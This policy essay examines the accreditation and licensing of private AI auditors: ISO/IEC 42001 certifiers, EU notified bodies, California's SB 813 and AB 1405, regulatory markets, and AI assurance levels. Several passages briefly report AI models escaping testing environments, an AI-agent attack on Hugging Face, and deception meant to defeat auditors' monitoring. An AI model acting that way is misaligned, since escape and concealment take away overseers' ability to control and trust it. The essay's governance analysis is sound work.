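Peer evaluators test whether an accreditation body meets these rules. They visit its office, read its files on certifiers and go along on some of its assessments. These can include witnessed audits, where the evaluators watch the body's assessors observe a certifier's auditors at work with a client. The evaluators return periodically, normally within four years.

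Mutual recognition lets a customer in Germany or Japan rely on the Pune firm's accreditation without a fresh assessment there. But NABCB has to obtain this recognition scope by scope. Its recent announcements include separate signings for educational organizations' management systems, a scheme on animal feed ingredients, and validation and verification. A foreign buyer would therefore need to check whether an accreditation body's recognition covers ISO/IEC 42001.

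IAF ceased operations on 1 January 2026. Its successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over its recognition arrangement and its role in setting common deadlines. For example, it has set a 36-month transition to the new standard on certifying people, which IAS (2026), an American accreditation body, applies to its certifiers. DAkkS reported that 41 WTO countries had demanded significant changes to the new organization's documents, and it considered the negotiations successful.

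The change matters for AI because some rules are still missing. Under its criteria, NABCB must adopt any mandatory document on AI management systems that IAF or the Asia-Pacific group issues, and settle open points case by case in the meantime. IAF can no longer write such a document, so its successor or the regional group would have to. If every accreditation body decides these points case by case, they may well disagree about who is fit to audit a frontier developer.

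### One accreditation body or several

European Union law prevents accreditation bodies from competing within a country. Regulation 765/2008 requires each member state to appoint a single not-for-profit accreditation body, as Britain does. A certifier must normally apply to the body in the country where it is established. It may apply to another member state's body if its own country has none, or if the national body does not cover the activity or has not passed peer evaluation for it. According to the regulation's preamble, competition is barred because it could turn accreditation into a commercial service.

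The United States has no such monopoly. ANAB and IAS (2025) both accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, so a certifier can compare their fees, waiting times and reputations. Competition may make accreditation cheaper and faster. It also lets a certifier that finds one body too demanding switch to another, and an accreditation body that depends on fees has some reason to keep its customers happy. Peer evaluation is supposed to stop this from lowering standards, but each body undergoes it only every few years.

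Europe's national accreditation monopolies are incomplete because certifiers operate across borders. The German certifier DQS obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation from ANAB (DQS, 2026). TÜV NORD, another German group, holds accreditations from UKAS and the Dutch accreditation body, RvA. BSI holds accreditations from all three bodies, which it describes as a world first (BSI, 2026). A group with several accreditations faces more assessors, but it can keep issuing accredited certificates if one body suspends it.

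### How many certifiers have accreditation

Certifiers' announcements give a minimum count of accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* describes the firm as the first that ANAB accredited for the standard. DEKRA's *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) and Perry Johnson Registrars report other ANAB accreditations. In Britain, LRQA has announced UKAS accreditation, and Manufacturing Chemist (2026) reported that UKAS had also accredited ISOQAR. The first accreditation in Japan took effect on 14 January 2026, according to TÜV Rheinland (2026).

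| Accreditation body | Certifiers with announced accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| ANAB (United States) | BSI, DEKRA, DQS, Perry Johnson Registrars, Schellman |
| UKAS (Britain) | BSI, ISOQAR, LRQA, TÜV NORD |
| RvA (Netherlands) | BSI, TÜV NORD |
| Standards Council of Canada | MHM Advisory |
| ISMS-AC (Japan) | TÜV Rheinland Japan |

These announcements cover ten certifiers with 13 accreditations from five bodies. The true total is almost certainly higher, since not every certifier issues a press release and UKAS alone had 19 applicants in its first two groups. Certificates are harder to count because certifiers keep their own registers and the announcements don't include totals.

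### What an unaccredited certificate is worth

A firm does not generally need accreditation to sell an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, quoted by Sartoretto, warns about cheap offers from unaccredited firms. Costa's firm sells accredited certificates and so gains from the warning, but the warning is sound because no independent body has checked an unaccredited certifier's competence or impartiality.

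An unaccredited certificate is still some evidence, because it shows that a named firm looked at the client and put its conclusion in writing. The audit may have been excellent. Some early certificates were unaccredited only because accreditation did not exist yet, and BSI was the first certifier to receive it from UKAS. But with an unaccredited certificate, the hospital group in the earlier example would have to find out for itself who the auditors were, how long they stayed, and whether the firm had also advised the developer. If the certifier refused to answer, the group would have no accreditation body to complain to.

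Buyers should check the accreditation body's directory instead of trusting a logo, and should confirm that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB's *Artificial Intelligence* states that ANAB is not affiliated with an organization called AQAI and directs readers to ANAB's directory.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives outside assessors, called notified bodies, a legal role that ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers don't have. Member states designate these organizations to carry out assessments that EU product law requires. Under the AI Act, notified bodies assess high-risk systems, but the law often relies on providers to assess their own systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring.

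Biometric systems are the main uses on the Act's high-risk list that may need assessment by a notified body. They include remote identification, emotion recognition and certain systems that sort people into categories. A provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonized European standards may either do its own check or use a notified body. If it has not, or if the standards do not exist, it must use a notified body. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the law on those products already requires.

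A notified body examines the system more closely than a management-system auditor does. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, a notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. The Act also lets it request further tests, or run them itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's.

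Accreditation can support designation but does not replace it. A candidate applies to the notifying authority in its member state and attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. Otherwise it must supply documents that prove it meets the Act's requirements on competence, independence and resources. The Commission and other member states then have two weeks to object if the application included a certificate, and two months if it did not. A member state may also have its national accreditation body assess and monitor candidates.

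In March 2026, DEKRA announced that the Dutch accreditation body had accredited it to assess the three categories of biometric system, but by October it had not announced its designation as a notified body under the EU AI Act. BSI was still working towards designation and offered its biometric assessment as a pilot. Biometric Update surveyed seven organizations in this market and described none as an AI Act notified body. The EU has moved the deadline for these high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which leaves some time for designations.

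None of this covers a frontier developer's decision that its model is below a biological-risk threshold. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Under that chapter, the Commission's AI Office supervises the models' providers, and no notified body assesses a model before release. If another company builds such a model into an emotion-recognition product, a notified body may examine how the product works but would have no reason to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

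### Britain's preference for certifying people

The UK government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025, considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: professional certification for individuals, certification of the processes they use, and accreditation of the firms that employ them. The government put professional certification first. According to UKAS, the government's commitments included professionalizing the field, strengthening skills frameworks, improving information sharing and launching an innovation fund.

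The order makes sense given what each option needs before it can start. A professional scheme can begin with a code of conduct and a broad list of skills, and its organizers can revise both as methods change. Practitioners must agree on a process before it can be certified. Accreditation needs a published standard for the service and assessors who can tell good work from bad, and much AI assurance has neither. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is further along because ISO has published standards for both the client and the certifier.

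Professional certification does little to address problems with an evaluator's employer. A certified evaluator may work for a firm that gets most of its income from one developer, or that lets the developer edit the report. Accreditation bodies examine the firm's finances and contracts directly. UKAS presents its work as a contribution to the roadmap, and the two approaches can coexist. For example, an accreditation body could accept a respected professional certificate as evidence that an auditor is competent.

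### The case for accreditation and the problem of competence

One advantage of accreditation is that it already exists. UKAS went from eight pilot applicants to a regular programme without a new law or agency, and it could draw on established rules about conflicts of interest, appeals and complaints. Frontier developers sell their models in many countries, so a certificate that buyers recognize abroad saves them from repeating the same audit in each one. Accreditation also discourages leniency. An evaluator that works only under private contracts can lose customers for being too strict, but an accreditation body can counter that pressure by withdrawing accreditation from certifiers that are too lenient.

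These are good reasons to use the system for work that its assessors know how to judge. UKAS can assess whether a body certifies gas fitters properly because engineers broadly agree on how to install a boiler safely. An assessor who watches an examiner pass a candidate who fitted a flue badly knows that the examiner has made a mistake.

Dangerous-capability testing has no such settled practice. Suppose an assessor watches an auditor accept the example developer's score of 52% on multiple-choice virology questions. Specialists could disagree about whether the auditor was wrong to accept it, so the assessor has no agreed answer against which to judge the auditor.

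An assessor in that position will tend to rely on what can be counted, such as years of work, hours of training and days of supervised audits. Those numbers help exclude plainly unqualified people. In information security, however, the 2024 edition of ISO/IEC 27006-1 removed numerical requirements for auditors' experience and training, according to IAF. Assessors therefore have to rely more on their own judgement of whether an auditor can do the job, which is easier in a field with a long record of audits than in one where the first accreditations are at most two years old.

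The Canadian pilot tested both management systems and individual AI products, and its organizers concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general". Sartoretto reports that they recommend adding sector schemes with testable criteria and sampling rules for higher-risk uses, as forestry and food safety have done. This would be a partial remedy, because it would reduce differences in interpretation and give assessors more specific things to look for when they watch an audit.

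Defenders of accreditation can also argue that it doesn't have to wait for agreement on competence. UKAS's technical committee exists partly to create that agreement, and assessors who see many certifiers at work can notice which practices work well. It is reasonable to hope for agreement this way on the ordinary parts of an AI audit, such as inventories, data records and change control. But it takes experiments to establish how well a test score predicts what a novice could do in a laboratory, and a committee cannot settle that by consensus. Peer evaluation doesn't solve this either, because the evaluators come from other accreditation bodies that also lack agreed methods.

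## Proposals and laws for licensing private verifiers of AI

Accreditation assessors judge certifiers mainly by their procedures and staff, which is hard in a field without agreed methods. Advocates of licensing would rather have governments judge private verifiers by results. If a government can define the outcome it wants and tell whether companies achieve it, it doesn't have to approve every verifier's methods and can instead remove verifiers whose clients fall short.

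### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, call a system of licensed private regulators a regulatory market. Their paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes companies and non-profits that compete to sell their services to the businesses they regulate. Each regulator needs a government licence wherever it operates, and to keep the licence it must show that its approach achieves the outcomes the government has set. In the version set out in their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), governments would audit the regulators and require businesses to buy from one of them, but a business could choose its regulator and later switch to another.

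One of their examples is AI used in hiring. Suppose a government requires that such software recommend equally qualified men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other, and it licenses three regulators. The first sends matched pairs of fictitious applications through its clients' software, the second examines the training data, and the third installs a program that logs every recommendation. Employers choose a regulator by price and convenience. After a year, the government samples hiring decisions and finds an average gap of one point among clients of the first two regulators and six points among clients of the third. It can withdraw the third regulator's licence without having decided in advance which method was best.

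These regulators could write rules, monitor clients and penalize violations, as a public agency does. Hadfield and Clark also expect them to invent new regulatory tools, and give investment in such tools as a key reason for their proposal.

The case for licensing private regulators is strong where a public agency would struggle to keep up. If an agency chooses a poor test, the whole industry must use it until someone changes the rule. A licensed regulator that makes the same mistake misleads only its own clients, and its competitors have a commercial reason to find a better test. The government still decides how much harm to accept, which is the decision that most needs democratic authority. A private regulator whose clients kept causing harm also could not defend itself by showing that it had followed every procedure correctly, as an accredited certifier could.

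### Ball's exchange of certification for legal protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, names Hadfield and Clark's work among his largest sources of inspiration, but his proposal lets developers choose whether to join. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would attract developers by protecting those who join from some lawsuits.

These lawsuits are in tort, the branch of law that lets people claim compensation for wrongful injury or loss. Ball accepts that a developer should pay when its own conduct injures someone, but he objects to making it pay for what its customers do. Fraud victims can't sue the telephone company whose lines the fraudster used, and he argues that AI will be the same kind of platform, with an even wider range of uses. He also worries that judges and juries without expertise in AI would set the first standards of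 care through a series of unusual cases.

Under his plan, a legislature sets up a commission of appointed outsiders and officials from agencies with AI expertise. The commission licenses private bodies that are technically and legally credible and independent of the industry. Each body publishes safety and security standards and conducts yearly audits of the developers that sign up. Certified developers get a safe harbour from tort suits over harm that others cause by misusing their models.

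If a criminal used a certified model to write software that locked a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal, but it could sue the developer only if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The safe harbour doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so it probably wouldn't have covered the attacks that AI agents carried out in 2026 while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability.

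Ball wants the commission to be able to license bodies, investigate them and revoke their licences, but not to make broad rules. It would therefore have no government targets to measure verifiers against at first, and would judge whether a verifier had been negligent, for example by ignoring a client's violations. Ball suggests that lawmakers could add targets, such as a number of injuries or incidents of property damage, once there is enough data.

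The verifiers Ball proposes would examine the whole company. He argues that individual models are a poor unit for regulation because developers update them almost weekly, and that a company's research practices and internal processes matter too. Such an audit would overlap with one under ISO/IEC 42001, but Ball also expects verifiers to develop their own tests of models.

### Fathom's independent verification organizations

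Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, when he published his framework. Fathom promotes a similar model and calls the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). The policy analyst Keller Scholl, who opposes the model, writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that under this model the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licenses the IVOs. A developer that opts in must be certified by an IVO and in return gets partial protection from certain kinds of liability.

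Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants to separate technical findings from political decisions. An IVO would report, for example, that a model can break into a particular kind of network, and elected officials would decide what to do about such models. Scholl doubts that the two will stay separate, noting that evidence of vaccine safety has not kept vaccines out of politics. Even if the public keeps arguing, though, officials are better placed with a reliable finding than with only the developer's word.

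| | Regulatory markets | Ball's framework | Fathom's IVO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Who sets the standard? | Government sets outcomes; private regulators choose the methods | Each private body writes its own standards | Government sets outcomes |
| Who pays the verifier? | The regulated company | The developer, by implication | The developer |
| What does the developer gain? | It meets its legal duty and can choose its regulator | Protection from tort suits over misuse by others | Partial protection from certain liability |
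| What penalties does the verifier hold? | Penalties for violating its rules | Withdrawal of certification and legal protection | Withdrawal of certification |
| How does the verifier lose its licence? | It fails to achieve the required outcomes | The commission finds it negligent | It fails to ensure the required outcomes |

The difference in penalties affects how a verifier would treat an ordinary violation. If a developer ran its required safety tests a week late, a regulator in Hadfield and Clark's market could fine it and keep it as a client. Scholl complains that the only meaningful penalty available to Fathom's IVOs would cut off their own revenue, and Ball's verifiers appear to have much the same problem. Both would probably overlook the delay, and the developer would learn that small violations go unpunished.

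### How SB 813 lost its reward for developers

California became the first state to legislate on licensing private verifiers of AI when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, Senate Bill 813, grew out of Fathom's proposal, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

The bill changed a great deal in the legislature. Under an early version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have needed a plan for dealing with specific high-impact risks, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and models that act autonomously or copy themselves out of a developer's control. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that a developer with a certified model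 had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise (a "rebuttable presumption").

Legislators later dropped the presumption and replaced the Attorney General with a new state commission. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the commission would have published two levels of standards for assessing AI, one for compliance with California law and a more advanced one for safety. The final law keeps the designation of IVOs but drops the commission, the state's own safety standards, and most of the legal benefit of using an IVO.

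### AB 1405 and the registration of auditors

The companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without first registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer or user of AI needs in order to comply with state law.

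That definition matters for frontier models because an earlier law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An outside auditor who checks whether a developer's controls meet that requirement would have to register. A laboratory that only tested a model on virology questions and reported the score probably would not, because it would not be assessing controls for legal compliance. The compulsory law may therefore not cover some of the people whose work matters most to a threshold determination.

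According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, an auditor registers by providing its name and contact details, the laws it audits against, the services it offers, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of ISO. The list includes no test of competence. An accredited certifier can mention its accreditation, but an auditor without any can also register.

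The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor may not take on a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.

Legislators relaxed the rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version barred auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version forbids them to seek, negotiate or accept one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer the day after finishing. Because a few companies employ many of the specialists in this field, the prospect of a job might make an auditor more lenient.

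The audit report must set out the audit's scope, objectives, limitations, results and supporting documents, and whether the client followed its own internal safety standards. It must also include a signed and dated statement that the auditor complied with the law. Auditors must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

The report must also include remediation measures for any deficiencies. An accredited certifier could have trouble meeting this requirement, because the international rules allow it to record a nonconformity but not to suggest a remedy. It could perhaps satisfy both by having the client propose the measures and then recording them.

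Members of the public can report misconduct through the registry. The agency may investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

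### What designation under SB 813 involves

SB 813 creates a voluntary tier above registration. An auditor can apply to the same agency to be designated an IVO. The designation means the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying the metrics and methods it uses to do so.

The agency writes the detailed criteria, but the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) names four things it must at least consider:

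- whether the applicant assesses risks and identifies the metrics and methods it uses;
- whether it employs or engages people with enough technical expertise;
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- whether it is free from the assessed company's control.

These criteria apply to a system or model "in operation", so it is not entirely clear how they apply to tests before release, when developers make many threshold determinations.

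The assessed company may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report but doesn't address the more common worry that an IVO will be lenient with a developer to win next year's contract.

The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account factors such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. The text does not mention harm caused by the models an IVO has assessed. An IVO could lose its designation for incompetence after a client suffers a disaster, but the disaster alone would not trigger the loss, whereas in a regulatory market it would.

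Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. The report summarizes its standards and methods and describes relevant changes in its governance or funding. An IVO may redact information for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, but it must explain the redaction in general terms and keep the unredacted version for five years.

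No developer has to hire an IVO, and designation is not a state endorsement of any model. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed in accordance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The clause gives weight to the fact that the audit was performed and does not mention the auditor's findings or IVOs. An IVO's conclusion that a model was below a biological threshold therefore has no special legal force, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give it. According to the law-firm summary on Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the exact meaning is unclear.

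It is also unclear which standards will count. The agency must consider existing standards and align its criteria with established audit frameworks where practicable. If the agency identified ISO/IEC 42001, the developer in the earlier example could cite its management-system audit in court under the same clause that would cover thorough capability tests.

Registration under AB 1405 is a licence, since nobody may conduct a covered audit without it, but it requires little proof of competence. SB 813 requires more proof for designation, but auditors can work without being designated, and designation apparently has no separate legal effect.

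### Neither law requires proof that a test is valid

SB 813 comes closest, since it requires an applicant for IVO status to list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and to supply any documents the agency needs to check that the application is accurate. But an accurate application can describe poor tests. For example, an applicant could truthfully state that it uses several hundred multiple-choice virology questions, and the law would not require it to show that the score predicts whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work.

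The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the law requires IVOs to "use credible methodologies". The statute doesn't require this, but the agency could when it writes the criteria. The statute's list of four considerations is only a minimum, so the agency could ask every applicant for evidence that its tests measure the capabilities it says they measure.

Neither the legislature's summary of AB 1405 nor Mondaq's list of report contents includes such a requirement. The duty to describe an audit's limitations might lead a conscientious auditor to admit that nobody had validated a test, but a less careful one could write only that the audit relied on information from the client.

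### Executive Order N-9-26 and the November report

Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September, nine days after signing the laws. It followed incidents that included an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The order moved the deadline for publishing the IVO criteria and procedures from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. It also moved the opening of the auditor registry up to 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the date. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

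The order also convened a group of experts to recommend stronger laws within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the proposals they were to consider. One would place a designated IVO inside each frontier developer's offices to conduct regular audits and evaluations. Another would require that the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments developers file with the state be verified against standards that an IVO considers adequate. The group was also to consider an emergency shutdown mechanism for frontier models, which an IVO would regularly check, and a wider definition of the safety incidents that companies must report.

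Newsom published the group's recommendations on 18 November. Hadfield, who helped propose regulatory markets, was one of the group's four members and has now advised a government on building something similar. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the group wants the state, rather than companies, to set baseline standards for all AI developers. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. This would reverse the clause in SB 813 that makes using an IVO voluntary.

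According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the group would also replace the designation of IVOs with a state licence. California could revoke the licence of any IVO that lacked sufficient independence or technical expertise. The group says the state should consider assigning auditors itself, so that companies no longer choose who assesses them. A surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud service. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, down from 15 days.

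None of this is law yet. California's legislators can introduce bills starting on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Whether developers would choose the most lenient verifier

Scholl's main argument against Fathom's model is that competition among verifiers will discourage thorough testing. Developers want certificates quickly and cheaply, so an IVO that tests more than the government's minimum, and therefore takes longer and charges more, loses clients to one that tests only the minimum. He compares IVOs with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose penalties came too late and were too small to change their behaviour. He also doubts that customers will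 demand strict verification, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it.

Hadfield and Clark anticipated part of this objection. In their market, regulators compete on cost and convenience but not on quality, because a regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes the government requires loses its licence. In the hiring example, the regulator with the six-point gap might be the cheapest, but it would soon lose its licence. Their reply works if the government can detect poor quality before much harm occurs and is willing to act.

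Under Ball's proposal, when the commission revokes a verifier's licence, every developer certified by that verifier loses its legal protection. If one developer's model causes a major harm and its verifier, known to be lax, loses its licence as a result, the verifier's other clients lose their protection too, even if their own models were safe. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid verifiers that accept careless ones.

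Revocation is a serious threat, but its severity makes it hard to use. Ball, in an exchange with readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, called it "a really expensive thing for a state to do" and said the harm would have to be quite bad. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one verifier might certify half of them, and a commission would hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits because of one bad audit. A moderately lax verifier could probably operate for years. Accreditation bodies face the same difficulty when they consider withdrawing accreditation, although their clients risk losing a certificate rather than protection against large damages.

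Voluntary schemes also limit how strict a verifier can be. A developer will accept demanding tests only if the protection is worth more to it than the trouble and the risk of failing. Under SB 813, the benefit is that an audit is "relevant" in court, so a strict IVO has little to offer apart from its reputation.

Evaluators already feel some of this pressure. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CalMatters that evaluators say they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in" (*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, carried by Jefferson Public Radio). Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. A licence would not relieve that pressure if developers still chose and paid their verifiers.

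Having the state assign verifiers would help more, because a verifier that could not lose a client by failing it would have less reason to be lenient. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. That is true of random assignment, but the state could keep verifiers competing by giving more work to those that found serious faults others had missed. It would need some way to tell real faults from exaggerated ones, or it would reward verifiers for exaggerating. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. Pooling would make evaluators less financially dependent on the developers they evaluate, though a developer could still favour evaluators it liked when deciding whom to give access.

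### Whether governments can measure the outcome

Licensing by results depends on results that the government can observe. It can count thousands of hiring recommendations, but catastrophes are too rare to measure this way.

Suppose a state sets the acceptable risk of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 per developer per year, and a licensed verifier oversees five developers for ten years. That makes 50 developer-years. If the verifier is so lax that the true risk is ten times the limit, or one in 100, the chance that nothing goes wrong in that period is:

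0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

After a decade, a verifier that just meets the limit would have a clean record with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95, and the lax verifier would have one with probability of about 0.6. The government could hardly tell the two apart unless a catastrophe, which the state wanted to prevent, exposed the lax one. Assuming independent years and a constant risk, showing with 95% confidence that the risk was within the limit would take almost 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe.

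Supporters of licensing can reply that a regulator doesn't have to wait for disasters, because it can count the lesser events that tend to precede them, such as a model leaving its test environment or a safeguard failing against a known attack. By November 2026, Newsom's office was citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A regulator could ask a verifier to explain why its clients accounted for most of these incidents, if they did. Having such incidents to count makes licensing by results more practical for containment and cybersecurity than it was when Ball wrote in 2025. The method depends on honest and prompt reporting, which the expert group's 48-hour rule would support.

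The government would have fewer outcomes to count for biological risk. A model might be able to help a novice produce a pathogen for a year before anyone tries, and officials might never learn which model an attacker used. The government would have to rely on test results instead, so it would need to know whether the tests are valid, a problem that judging by outcomes was meant to avoid.

Readers of Ball's newsletter also raised this point, one writing that no existing safety assessment was good enough to support a certification. Ball agreed, though he thought this was less true than a year earlier, and he expected the methods to be more mature by the time any such scheme could start. Others objected that a safe harbour would remove the threat of liability for unforeseen dangers, where standards were weakest. Ball replied that companies often ignore liabilities large enough to bankrupt them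 because planning for such an event seems pointless. He was also open to weaker versions of the safe harbour, such as ending full protection above a set amount of damage (his paper suggests $500 million) or making a developer retroactively liable for harm so egregious that it loses its certification.

Those changes would preserve some deterrence, but verifiers still wouldn't know what to test. The expert group recommends basing revocation on independence and expertise, which avoids part of the problem because a state can already examine both. But this would make regulatory markets somewhat less appealing, because officials would again be judging verifiers by their staff and finances, much as accreditation assessors do.

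### Whether licensing suits the harm and the available expertise

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford University, examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and raises a broader doubt about AI regulation. The paper uses "licensing" to mean permission to develop or operate AI, not to verify it, but two of its arguments also apply to verifiers.

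They warn of regulatory mismatch, in which a rule does not address the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, they argue that the added danger of biological weapons from language models was still unclear, since much of the same information was available on Wikipedia, and that controls on laboratories and suppliers of materials might do more. If they are right, a state could license excellent verifiers of language models and barely reduce the risk of a biological attack.

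Their evidence is from 2023 and cannot establish what later models can do. A model that answers questions while an experiment is failing may help a novice more than an encyclopedia does. The general point still holds, though, because a verifier can only reduce risks that the developer controls. A state can have both verifiers and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and the checks would be useful even if every frontier model had passed an honest test.

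Their other argument concerns capacity. When they wrote, they found no US agency positioned or resourced to audit AI, and they considered it notoriously difficult to ensure that outside auditors are independent and accurate. A licensing authority needs fewer specialists than an agency that does all the testing itself. It still needs some, because officials who can't follow a dispute about test design can't judge whether a verifier is competent or merely persuasive. California's law has the Government Operations Agency consult auditors and academics and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the subject well, but their employers benefit from criteria that are easy to meet.

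The software industry group BSA instead concludes from the lack of expertise that SB 813 risks favouring particular methods and benchmarks too early. It argues that lawmakers should decide where independent verification is necessary before they regulate the organizations that might perform it. Early criteria can persist out of habit. If the first IVOs all listed the same virology benchmark, for example, later applicants might copy it because the agency had accepted it before. SB 813 partly addresses this risk by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and practice change.

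Waiting also has a downside, because developers are already hiring evaluators on terms that neither the public nor the state can see. Guha and colleagues themselves recommend exploring ways to oversee third-party audits and collecting reports of harmful incidents, but they advise against a new super-agency for AI. Licensing verifiers is compatible with that advice. A cautious agency could begin by checking applicants' independence, staff and records, and by requiring them to publish whatever evidence they have that their tests are valid. It would not have to approve any particular test yet.

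## Other ways to supervise frontier evaluators

Licensing requires a government to judge private verifiers in a field where specialists still disagree about methods. Some people would give that job to a professional oversight body, like the one that supervises the auditors of listed companies. Others would have public bodies run the most sensitive tests themselves, or would require developers to buy insurance and let the insurer choose the evaluator.

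### An audit profession with levels of assurance

Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and colleagues have written the most detailed plan for an audit profession. Under their plan, auditors would check practices and safety claims across the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company. For example, a developer may tightly control its public chatbot while its engineers use a more capable internal model with broader permissions. It may also add a web-search tool to the product a week after the auditor tested it.

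Ruling out every such error would take years of work and full access to the company. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much checking supports a conclusion. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off; selected documents and key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
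| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; the model with all safeguards removed; decision records; staff across departments | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of every model; any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
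| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware and facilities at short notice | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was already feasible and that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

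Even an AAL-1 audit of the developer whose model scored 52% on virology questions would include the auditor's own tests of dangerous capabilities, which an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does not have to run. The auditor would probably notice that the model was refusing to answer some questions, but it would still take the company's word for much else, such as how closely staff follow the written procedures. At AAL-2, the auditor could remove every safeguard, repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model it examined was the one on sale. It could not be very confident that the company had no stronger, undisclosed model until AAL-3, when it would be tracking how the company used its computing power.

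A stated level would also help the hospital group that wants to buy access. A typical AAL-1 conclusion might be that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. From that sentence, the group could learn how long the auditors tested the model and what access they had to it, neither of which it can learn from a management-system certificate.

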